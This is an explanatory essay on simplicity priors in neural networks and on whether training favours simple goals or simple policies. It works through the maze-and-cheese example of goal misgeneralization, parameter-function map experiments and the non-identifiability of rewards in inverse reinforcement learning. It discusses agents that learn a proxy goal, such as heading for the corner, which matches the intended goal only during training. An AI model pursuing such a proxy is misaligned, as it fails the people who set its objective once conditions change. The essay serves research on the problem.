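# Simple policies versus simple goals under a neural network simplicity prior

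## Policies, goals and planners

A sizeable neural network can represent an enormous number of functions, many of which fit the same training data equally well. Trained networks tend to settle on functions with short descriptions, a tendency researchers call a simplicity bias. A simplicity prior expresses this bias as a probability distribution over functions before any data arrive. In AI safety, the functions that matter most are those that choose actions, because people want to know what a trained agent will aim at in situations unlike those it trained in. This raises the question of whether training, if it favours simple behaviour, also favours simple goals.

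The usual toy example is a mouse in a maze, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2019. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by altering a game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Each episode has a new maze, and the mouse earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the upper right corner during training. A mouse that has learned "go to the cheese" therefore takes the same routes and collects the same reward as one that has learned "go to the corner". They behave differently only when someone moves the cheese. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, their trained agent still headed for the corner. A more recent version, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), has the cheese at the top left and a reward of +1 for collecting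 it.

### The parts of an agent

A *state* is the full situation at one moment, including the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The mouse sees an image of the whole maze, so its input is equivalent to the state. An *action* is one step up, down, left or right. The *training distribution* is the probability of each maze appearing in training. Here it covers a vast number of wall layouts, but assigns probability zero to any maze with the cheese outside the upper right corner.

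A *policy* is a function from states to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a policy picks exactly one action in each state, while in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), it can assign probabilities to several. This difference matters little here. It matters much more that a policy covers every state, including those that never occur in training. Once training ends, the mouse's weights determine what it will do when the cheese is at the lower left, even if nobody ever tests that case.

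A *reward function* assigns a score to each state, or to each action in a state. Let R_cheese give 1 when the mouse stands on the cheese and 0 otherwise, and let R_corner give 1 when the mouse stands on the upper right square and 0 otherwise. These two functions are equal in every state that training can produce. A *goal* here is a reward function that an agent may pursue well or badly, and it need not be the one the programmers used. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which the programmers reward, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to optimise. A policy is *consistent with training* if it earns full reward on the training mazes. A goal is consistent with training if an agent that pursued it competently would earn full reward on them, which is true of both R_cheese and R_corner.

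For a mouse to act on a scoring rule, something has to turn scores into steps. Armstrong and Mindermann, who study how to work out what humans want, call this a *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π, and it captures all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. The pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy.

One policy can have several decompositions. Suppose the mouse always goes to the upper right corner, wherever the cheese is. A planner that finds shortest paths to high-scoring squares will produce this policy from R_corner. Now take a second planner, equally good at finding paths, that treats every maze as though the cheese lay in the upper right corner. Give it R_cheese and the same policy comes out, step for step. The first decomposition describes a competent pursuit of the corner, the second a deluded pursuit of the cheese,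 and no amount of watching the mouse will separate them, because there is no maze in which they differ. (There are also degenerate decompositions, which merely copy the whole policy into the planner or into the goal.)

### Counting simplicity in bits

Saying that one policy is simpler than another requires a measure of simplicity. The standard theoretical one is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. The description length K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. Most strings have no program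 much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

A policy can be written as a string by listing one action for each state. In a maze with 100 open squares, there are about 10,000 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, and specifying one of four moves takes two bits, so the full table takes about 20,000 bits. A table of random moves will have no description much shorter than this. The policy of going to the cheese has a much shorter description, because a one-page program that searches for the shortest path to the cheese can print the table for this maze and every other.

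Program length depends, of course, on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why the dependence has a limit. Take the shortest Java program that prints x, and put in front of it a LISP program that translates Java. The combination is a LISP program for x. So the LISP description is longer than the Java one by at most the length of the translator, whatever x happens to be, and the same argument works in the other direction. For any two general-purpose languages, then,

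|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the languages and not on x.

A fixed C hardly matters for very long strings, but "stand in the corner" is short, and *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that C can be arbitrarily large and can swamp the estimates for short strings. Kolmogorov, in a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, as opposed to tens of thousands. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could always choose a language in which a favoured planner-goal pair has the description "0" and every rival pair has an extremely long one. Also, no program can compute K for every string. One can bound it from above, for instance by the size of the string's compressed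 file from a program such as gzip, but one can't in general know how far the bound is above the true value.

A *simplicity prior* turns these lengths into probabilities. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes Solomonoff's method, in which the probability of x is the chance that a computer prints x when coin flips determine the bits of its program. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)). Other programs that print x add to the total, but if each program marks its own end, the coding theorem shows that the total exceeds 2^(−K(x)) by no more than a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, each extra bit in an object's shortest description halves its probability, so an object whose shortest description is ten bits shorter is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely.

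In the maze, R_cheese and R_corner explain the training behaviour equally well, so the training data leaves the prior odds between them unchanged. If the prior were over goals and R_corner were ten bits shorter than R_cheese, those odds would favour R_corner by about 1,000 to 1.

A ten-bit difference, which corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one, is small compared with a language constant in the hundreds of bits. In a language with grid coordinates built in, "the mouse is at column 25, row 25" is about as short as a goal can get. In a language built from the features of pictures, "the mouse touches the yellow thing" might well be shorter. Changing the language can therefore reverse those odds, and the invariance theorem does not rule this out for goals this small.

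### Simple functions, simple programs, simple goals

The bet's other condition, that the prior ranges over goals, needs more care because "simple" can describe several things in the same mouse.

Simplicity can be a property of the policy as a function from states to actions, or of the program that computes it, which in a trained network is the circuit of weights. K(π), the description length of the policy, measures the simplicity of the function and does not depend on how a particular network computes it. Suppose one network stores a separate route for each of many thousands of mazes, and another runs a compact search. If the two choose the same step in every state, they compute the same function, so K(π) is the same for both, although the first uses a far longer program. Finding a short program for a policy therefore gives an upper bound on K(π), but finding a long one establishes very little,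 since a shorter one may exist.

And it can attach to the goal. A goal is a function as well, but it takes in states and gives out scores where a policy gives out actions, so it has a description length of its own, K(R). The definitions do not force K(R) and K(π) to rise and fall together. They do allow one inequality, which Armstrong and Mindermann also use. Anyone who has a program for the planner and a program for the goal can run the first on the second and obtain the policy, so

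K(π) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + c,

where c is the small cost of the instruction to combine them. A short goal guarantees a short policy only when the planner is short too. In the other direction the inequality is no help at all. "Always step up" is about as simple as a policy can be, yet it is hard to say what a mouse that spends its life pressed against the top wall is after.

### Why goals looked like the simpler object

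The expectation that goals are simpler than behaviour comes largely from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They held that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ...", and presented this as a presupposition on which all of reinforcement learning rests. Abbeel and Ng repeated the statement almost word for word four years later, and The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, quotes the 2000 version.

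A reward function can specify a task much more briefly than a policy. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds, an agent moves around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a policy must give a move for each of 16,384 cells. The rewards are assigned to 64 large blocks of cells, and about nine in ten blocks have no reward, so a handful of numbers and their locations specify the goal. Abbeel and Ng also cite biomechanics, where researchers had explained primate limb movements by a single principle, that they minimize jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The maze illustrates "transferable", because R_cheese applies unchanged to a new layout, where a table of moves made for the old one would be useless.

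Ng and Russell built a preference for simple goals into their method. They noticed that many reward functions fit any given policy, and that a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, since no policy can then do better than another. To choose among the reward functions, they favoured, among other things, rewards that are small and that differ from zero in only a few states. This is close to a simplicity prior over goals, though it measures simplicity by the size of rewards rather than the length of programs.

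The claim has limits, some of which its proponents have noted. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. A goal may be as short as "personal happiness" in English, but it is hard to express happiness as a function of the states that a learning algorithm works with. A goal that is short in English may therefore be very long in the language in which simplicity is measured, so the language constant can't be ignored.

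Comparing a short reward function with a policy written out as a table leaves out the planner, without which the reward function doesn't define the policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm acts as the planner, so the engineer only has to supply the task. A trained mouse, however, must use its own weights for any planning it does in a new maze. The policy's description length can exceed the goal's by at most the length of the planner plus c, so the gap can be large only if the planner is itself long.

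Even so, the claim suggests an argument that training favours simple goals, though it works only if the pressure towards simplicity acts on the goal as a separate part of the agent. A preference for short policies acts only on the agent as a whole. The argument is that a general path-finder with one short goal takes much less describing than separate routes for thousands of mazes, so a pressure towards short descriptions should produce the path-finder and give it the shortest goal that fits the training. Langosco and colleagues reason along similar lines when they suggest that an agent may learn a proxy that goes along with the intended goal during training, because the proxy uses simpler features or ones that the network's biases favour.

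## What a neural network's simplicity prior is a prior over

The simplicity bias that researchers have measured in neural networks applies to the function from inputs to outputs that the whole network computes, not to a goal inside it. Much of the evidence comes from the physicist Ard Louis's group at Oxford. Since 2018, the group's basic experiment has been to give a network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many millions of times.

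### From weights to functions

A network's weights, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of the weights determines one function, f_θ, that the network computes. The *parameter-function map* takes θ to f_θ. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. In the maze, θ is the weights of the mouse's network, and f_θ is the mouse's policy.

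Many settings of the weights lead to the same function. If one swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the function stays as it was. Some functions have far more settings than others, and the prior P(f) measures how large a share each one has. Draw every weight at random, for instance from a bell curve centred on zero, which is roughly how engineers set up a network before training. The probability that the resulting network computes f is

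P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] P_par(θ) dθ,

where P_par is the distribution of the random draws, and the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 if they don't. Nothing in this definition mentions simplicity. That simple functions tend to have the larger shares is a finding, with a theoretical argument behind it.

### The simplicity bound

Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had worked out the argument for input-output maps in general, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to neural networks. It leads to the bound

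P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b),

where K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the description length of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

The idea behind the bound is that a probable output must have a short description. Someone who knew the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, in principle, work out the probability of every function, and then give short codewords to the probable ones, as Morse code gives short signals to common letters. A function with probability 1/1,024 would get a codeword of about ten bits. Since the codeword and the description of the network together pick out f,

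K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + C,

where C is roughly the length of the network's description. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+C). The version that researchers use in practice puts K̃ in place of K and lets a and b absorb the difference.

The argument requires the map to meet several conditions. It must be simple, or C will outweigh everything else. It must have many more inputs than outputs, so that outputs can differ in probability, and the outputs must themselves be numerous. It must be nonlinear, and it must not mostly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which have a short program but look complex to any practical measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. For a network with n binary inputs, the instructions for building it and evaluating it on every possible input take a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas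 a typical function of those inputs takes 2^n bits to write down. They describe the condition on pseudorandom outputs as the least understood, and they support it mainly by observing that no function in their samples was both probable and complex.

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it sets no minimum probability for a simple one. Even a network with no bias would satisfy it. There are 2^128 functions of seven binary inputs. If all of them were equally likely, each would have probability 2^(−128), and since none needs much more than 128 bits to describe, none would violate the bound. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, list this among the bound's limitations: it predicts that any bias will be towards simplicity but doesn't explain why there is a bias. They add that the rigorous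 proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only functions for which that complexity is large enough.

They then proved that a bias exists in one of the smallest cases, a *perceptron*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Let t be the number of input patterns, out of 2^n, for which it outputs 1. If the random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. With seven inputs, each value has probability 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, so each has a probability of about 1/900 on average. Each value of t in the middle of the range is shared by far more functions, so their average probability is much smaller.

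The perceptron also shows that a simple function can be improbable. "Answer 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is 1" is a short description, but no perceptron can compute this function, so its probability is zero. "Copy the last input" is at least as simple, and a perceptron can compute it. But in Mingard and colleagues' samples, functions that, like this one, answer 1 to exactly half of all patterns came up considerably less often than the most common functions. Similarly, "go to the cheese" could have a short description and still occupy very little of a given network's weight space.

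### Counting Boolean functions

Measuring P(f) directly requires a set of functions small enough for random draws to produce the same one repeatedly. Valle Pérez and colleagues used *Boolean functions*, which give an answer of 0 or 1 to each string of 0s and 1s. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. Seven binary inputs make 128 patterns, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. After checking that the network could compute almost any of these functions, they drew random weights up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared.

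Since K is uncomputable, they used a stand-in based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which is related to the methods used in zip files. It reads the string of answers from left to right and cuts it into words, producing few words if the string is repetitive. They averaged the number of words over a forward and a backward reading, then multiplied the average by 7, the base-2 logarithm of 128. A string of identical answers scores 7 by definition.

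All the functions that came up often had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency and found that the function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(89r). By that rule, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, whereas unbiased sampling would produce it once in 3 × 10^38. The rule implies that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of 10^10 can confirm only about ten of those, and the rest is extrapolation. The choice of distribution for the weights had very little effect. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function, gave similar results, as did a larger network that sorted 1,000 photographs.

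What these counts show about simplicity in general depends on how one interprets Lempel–Ziv complexity, which the Oxford group treats as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to the further suggestion that the network's prior is a proxy for Solomonoff's universal prior, because any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length and so has some simplicity bias. On this view, the experiments show only that random networks favour functions that are short by the Lempel–Ziv measure, applied to this particular table of answers. That is still informative, since the experimenters did not build the measure to fit the network. But it brings back the problem of the language constant. The measure moves in steps of 3.5 bits and detects repetition much better than other patterns. It can establish a trend across many tens of bits, but not which of two short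 functions a network will favour when they differ by ten bits in some other language.

### Changing the strength of the bias

The early experiments showed that random networks lean towards simple functions, and that trained networks generalise well when the true function is simple. But researchers couldn't alter the bias much, so some other property of networks might have produced the good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) largely overcame this limitation in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each neuron in a network passes the total of its weighted inputs through a fixed nonlinear function, the *activation function*. When that function is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, a wider spread of random weights pushes the network towards chaos, where small changes in the input produce large changes in the output, and the simplicity bias weakens. With the more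 common ReLU function, which replaces negative totals with zero, the spread makes hardly any difference.

They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 patterns until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test patterns. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias (a spread of 1) made markedly fewer errors than those with a weak one (a spread of 8). When it was very complex, both did badly. The strongly biased network typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one typically learned a more complex one.

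Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the growth in number cancels the fall in probability, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. They found this at a spread of 1. If the probability falls a little more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9K), then the functions at one level of complexity are together 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as those 100 bits simpler.

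Before training, even the strong bias only makes each particular simple policy more likely than each particular complex one. There are so many more complex policies that simple policies are still no more likely as a group. An argument that a trained mouse will have a simple policy must therefore also rely on the training data, which rule out most policies of both kinds.

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs, with errors increasing as the spread of the weights grew. These networks were too big for the full calculation, so the evidence that the same mechanism is at work is the similarity of the results. Later in 2025, Chang, Wang and Sun studied models of a more practical size in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images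 with text, by smoothing the activation function or rescaling the signals between layers. Fine-tuned models with a stronger bias did better on images from outside the training distribution, while models with a weaker bias did better on images that an attacker had altered to fool them. Simplicity in their work meant sensitivity to the broad shapes in an image relative to its fine detail. An older measure of sensitivity barely changed across the same models.

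Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, added the amount of data to the account. They model a learner as choosing the predictor with the smallest total cost

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of bits per example that p wastes by predicting imperfectly. With little data, the first term dominates and a crude shortcut wins. If a better predictor takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, it takes over at 10,000 examples. In their tests on coloured images of digits, the features that trained networks relied on shifted with the amount of data as the model predicted.

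More training therefore will not necessarily help the mouse. The policies of going to the corner and going to the cheese both fit every training maze perfectly, so D is zero for both, and the choice between them depends on the difference in L however large N becomes. More data would distinguish them only if some of the new mazes had the cheese outside the corner.

The simpler function may not be the one people want. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that explaining good generalisation by a simplicity bias presupposes that simpler solutions are better. The Oxford group defends this assumption for ordinary datasets, arguing that real-world data have a lot of structure. The assumption could easily fail in the maze, where going to the corner may be simpler than going to the cheese.

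### Gradient descent as a sampler

Nobody trains a useful network by drawing random weights until some happen to fit the data, so a further premise has to connect P(f) with trained networks. Given a training set S, discard every function that makes a mistake on S and rescale the probabilities of the rest:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. This is the Bayesian *posterior*. P(S) is the same for all the surviving functions, so the odds between any two of them remain exactly what they were before training. The premise is that *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard training method, ends up at each function about as often as the posterior predicts. SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on a small random batch of examples.

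The noise from random batches gives one theoretical reason to expect this. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if this noise were equally strong in every direction and stayed the same throughout training, SGD would behave like a particle jostled by heat, which at the right temperature visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. These conditions are idealised, so the case for the premise is mainly experimental.

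Valle Pérez and colleagues ran an initial test on their Boolean network. They used two variants of SGD, because the plain version often failed to fit the training set, and found that both reached individual functions about as often as random sampling would, with some scatter. The agreement was significantly worse when they assumed a narrower spread of weights in the prior. In related experiments, they found that the variance of the trained weights was about a tenth of what they had assumed, and took this as a possible sign that SGD adds its own bias.

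Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies from different random starting weights, stopped each one when it first classified the whole training set correctly, and recorded its answers on a test set. Copies with identical answers counted as the same function. They compared how often each function appeared with estimates of its posterior probability, calculated with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two correlated closely across several architectures, several variants of SGD, and datasets of digit images, clothing images and film reviews. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found the few functions with the highest probabilities. The choice of optimiser made small but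 measurable differences.

The functions in this comparison were lists of answers on test examples from the same dataset as the training examples. Two mice that act the same in every maze with the cheese in the corner would count as one function in such an experiment, even if they acted differently when the cheese was elsewhere. The close match between SGD and the posterior is therefore evidence about generalisation to examples like those in training, and extending it to unfamiliar mazes is an extrapolation. The networks were also classifiers trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas a reinforcement learning agent generates its own experience during training.

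Work in 2024 and after made the premise look weaker in one respect. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two sets of experiments with conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and these networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics on larger datasets and found that typical weights that fit the data generalised about as well as SGD-trained weights, or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks of 76,000 to 152,000 parameters in which each weight is either +1 or −1, and estimated how well a typical setting of the weights generalises if it fits all the training images. For their basic network, the accuracy on test images was as follows.

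| Training images | Digits, random weights that fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights that fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent did better throughout, by 30 percentage points on digits with 30 images and by 13.5 with 600. The gap also shrank in most of the other comparisons, though for a deeper network on digits it widened again between 300 and 600 images. So training contributes a good deal beyond the prior when there is little data, but the prior accounts for most of the result as the data increase. Binary weights are unusual, and Pakman and colleagues say they weren't trying to model modern large-scale training. Still, "SGD samples from the prior" looks like an approximation that improves as the data constrain the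 network more. That is a problem for questions about goals, which concern inputs that the data don't constrain.

The order in which networks learn raises a different doubt. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which SGD learned nearly linear functions first and more complex ones later. In one experiment, the input had one feature that could be classified with a single straight cut and another that required a more complicated rule. The trained networks relied on the first feature even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) trains the same network from the same starting weights on each of the 256 ways to label four objects (a red box, a blue box, a red circle and a blue circle), each with two binary digits. It attributes the network's bias towards simple labellings to how quickly the network learns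 them.

Networks also learn simple functions faster, but being quick to learn is different from occupying a large share of weight space. A training run that stops once it succeeds ends at the first adequate function it reaches, which may not be the one with the most weight settings. A mouse might learn to drift up and to the right early in training and then build its route-finding on that habit, regardless of P(f) for the finished policies.

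The prior also varies with the kind of network, as the tanh experiments showed. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) calculates which Boolean functions very large random networks typically compute, and finds that ReLU networks compute a more restricted set as they get deeper. Chang and colleagues found a stronger simplicity bias in one of the two standard designs for image models than in the other. Mingard and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the random network's simplicity bias. There is good evidence for a broad tendency towards simple functions, but much less for any particular odds between two policies of similar length.

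### One number for each function

Suppose all of these doubts were resolved, and someone knew P(f) exactly for every policy and knew that training sampled from it. They would still have only one number for each policy. Take again a stored table of routes and a compact search that yield the same policy π. Write A for the set of weights that implement the table and B for the set that implement the search. Then

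P(π) = P_par(A) + P_par(B) + …,

with a further term for every other mechanism that yields π. The search might occupy a thousand times as much of weight space as the table, or a thousandth as much, and the total could be the same in either case.

Goals pose the same problem. For the mouse that always goes to the upper right corner, P(π) doesn't give the relative probability of a competent pursuit of R_corner and a deluded pursuit of R_cheese, because both descriptions fit the same policy. P(π) can be used to compare a policy of going to the corner with a policy of going to the cheese, which are different functions. But comparing goals also requires a rule for assigning a goal to each policy, and the parameter-function map doesn't supply one.

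The distribution over weights, P_par, contains information that P(f) omits. A claim that training favours compact search over stored routes, or one internal representation of a goal over another, could therefore be true as a claim about weights or circuits. Quantities that depend on the weights include the local learning coefficient, which comes from the geometry of the loss around a trained network's weights, the number of parameters a network uses to represent a goal, and the overall size of the weights, which engineers often penalise during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising this size is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. The smallest weight size at which a network can compute a given function is one number per function. But the penalty acts on the network's current weights, so it could favour a search over a table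 even when both produce the same behaviour.

A claim of this kind needs its own evidence, because the Boolean experiments counted functions and didn't examine how networks computed them. It also faces a difficulty that claims about functions avoid. Doubling the weights into a neuron in a ReLU network and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged and, in any interesting sense, the mechanism too, but it usually changes the overall size of the weights. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this sort of sensitivity as a reason to measure simplicity on the function itself, by how sharply a network's outputs bend as its input moves from one data point to another. In their tests on image classifiers, this measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than weight size did. It is sensible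 for predicting accuracy, but any measure that depends only on the function will give a deluded cheese-seeker and a competent corner-seeker the same score.

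## How a prior over policies becomes a prior over goals

A goal usually fits many policies, and a policy fits infinitely many goals, so we can't turn the network's prior over policies, P(π), into a prior over goals just by relabelling the policies. That would work if policies and goals matched one to one.

### Many policies for one goal

The simplest reason that many policies can be optimal for the same goal is that actions can tie. Suppose a mouse is in an open 10 by 10 grid and its goal is the upper right corner. From any square outside the top row and the right-hand column, stepping up and stepping right are equally good, because both bring the mouse one step closer to the corner. There are 81 such squares, so at least 2^81 policies, or about 2 × 10^24, reach the corner as fast as possible from every square.

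Some of these policies are short to describe, such as "go up to the wall, then right". Most break the 81 ties without a pattern and take about 81 more bits to describe. Under a prior that halves a policy's probability for each extra bit, each of these longer policies is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they are roughly as probable as a simple one, as with the Boolean functions. So a goal's prior probability depends on how many policies achieve it and on how simple the simplest one is.

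Different planners produce more policies from the same reward. A mouse whose planner looks only five steps ahead wanders until it is within five steps of the corner. A common model of imperfect choice, *Boltzmann rationality*, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA). Here A is the action's expected total reward minus that of the best action available, and β is the planner's reliability. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows its policy approaches an optimal one. Each value of β turns the same R_corner into a different policy.

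### Many goals for one policy

The opposite problem, finding the goals that fit a given policy, is older than AI safety. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the costs a controller minimises from its optimal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the term *degeneracy* for the fact that many goals can fit the same policy. In current work on language models, *Learning from Failures* (2025) still lists degeneracy as a central limitation of inferring rewards from behaviour.

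Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit, for an agent that earns rewards by arriving in states. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows π, P_a holds those probabilities when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. The product (I − γP_π)^(−1) R gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under π. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from π lead to states worth more on average.

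The condition is linear in R, so if two reward functions satisfy it, their sum and any positive multiple of either do too. The zero reward, R = 0, always satisfies it.

Some of the alternatives are different ways of writing the same goal. Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. For rewards attached to states, they prove that a function is equivalent to R exactly when it equals αR + c, for some positive α and some constant c. Multiplying by α changes the units of reward, and c adds the same amount to every state. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are therefore the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

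If rewards can also depend on the move between states, there is a further family of equivalent goals. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s. If Φ measures how near the mouse is to the corner, then R′ adds a bonus for getting closer and a penalty for moving away. Over a whole run, the additions come to

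Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0),

because the potential of every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting state's potential is left, and the mouse can't change where it started. The best route under R is therefore still the best under R′. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless one assumes something more about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive linear rescaling may make the agent's behaviour suboptimal.

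A mouse that values being in the corner behaves just like one that also enjoys getting closer to it. The second goal takes longer to state, but both goals have the same optimal policies.

In one fixed environment, many more reward functions fit the same policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that an observer could not detect. If the observer sees a policy that takes every optimal action at least sometimes, one can assign any value to each state and set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short by any amount. An optimal policy never takes a suboptimal action, so it contains no information about how much worse such an action would be.

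A noisy agent's policy reveals more about its reward function. A Boltzmann-rational mouse takes a wrong turn often when the detour is short and rarely when it is long, so the frequency of each error measures how much reward the mouse loses by making it. Skalse and colleagues show that such a policy determines the reward function up to shaping and changes that leave the expected immediate reward of every action the same. Cao and colleagues explain the remaining ambiguity by counting. In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, the reward function has 400 numbers, one for each move in each square. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. This leaves 100 numbers free, one for each square, which correspond to how much the mouse values being there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) identifies the same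 result in a 2002 economics paper by Magnac and Thesmar, and adds that no amount of data from that one policy will remove the ambiguity.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless if every goal that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. Someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can use any goal that has the same optimal policies as the true goal. The zero reward doesn't help here because every policy is optimal under it.

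Two goals that produce the same behaviour can produce different behaviour when an action's consequences change. In a corridor where pressing "left" always moves the mouse one cell to the left, a reward for moving left and a reward for pressing "left" produce the same behaviour. If someone reverses the controls and the mouse learns again, a mouse whose goal is to move left will learn to press "right", while a mouse whose goal is to press "left" will keep pressing it and move right.

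Behaviour in the old corridor can't show which goal the mouse has, because the mouse never ends up further right after pressing "left" there, and its behaviour is compatible with any reward for that event. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on the next state. One can assign any expected rewards in the new environment to all the actions whose consequences differ between the old and new environments, and still find a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly.

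Shaping stays harmless in the new environment if the bonus depends on where the mouse actually ends up and the discount factor is the same. But if the bonus for pressing each key is fixed by where that key used to lead, the bonuses no longer cancel once the keys lead elsewhere.

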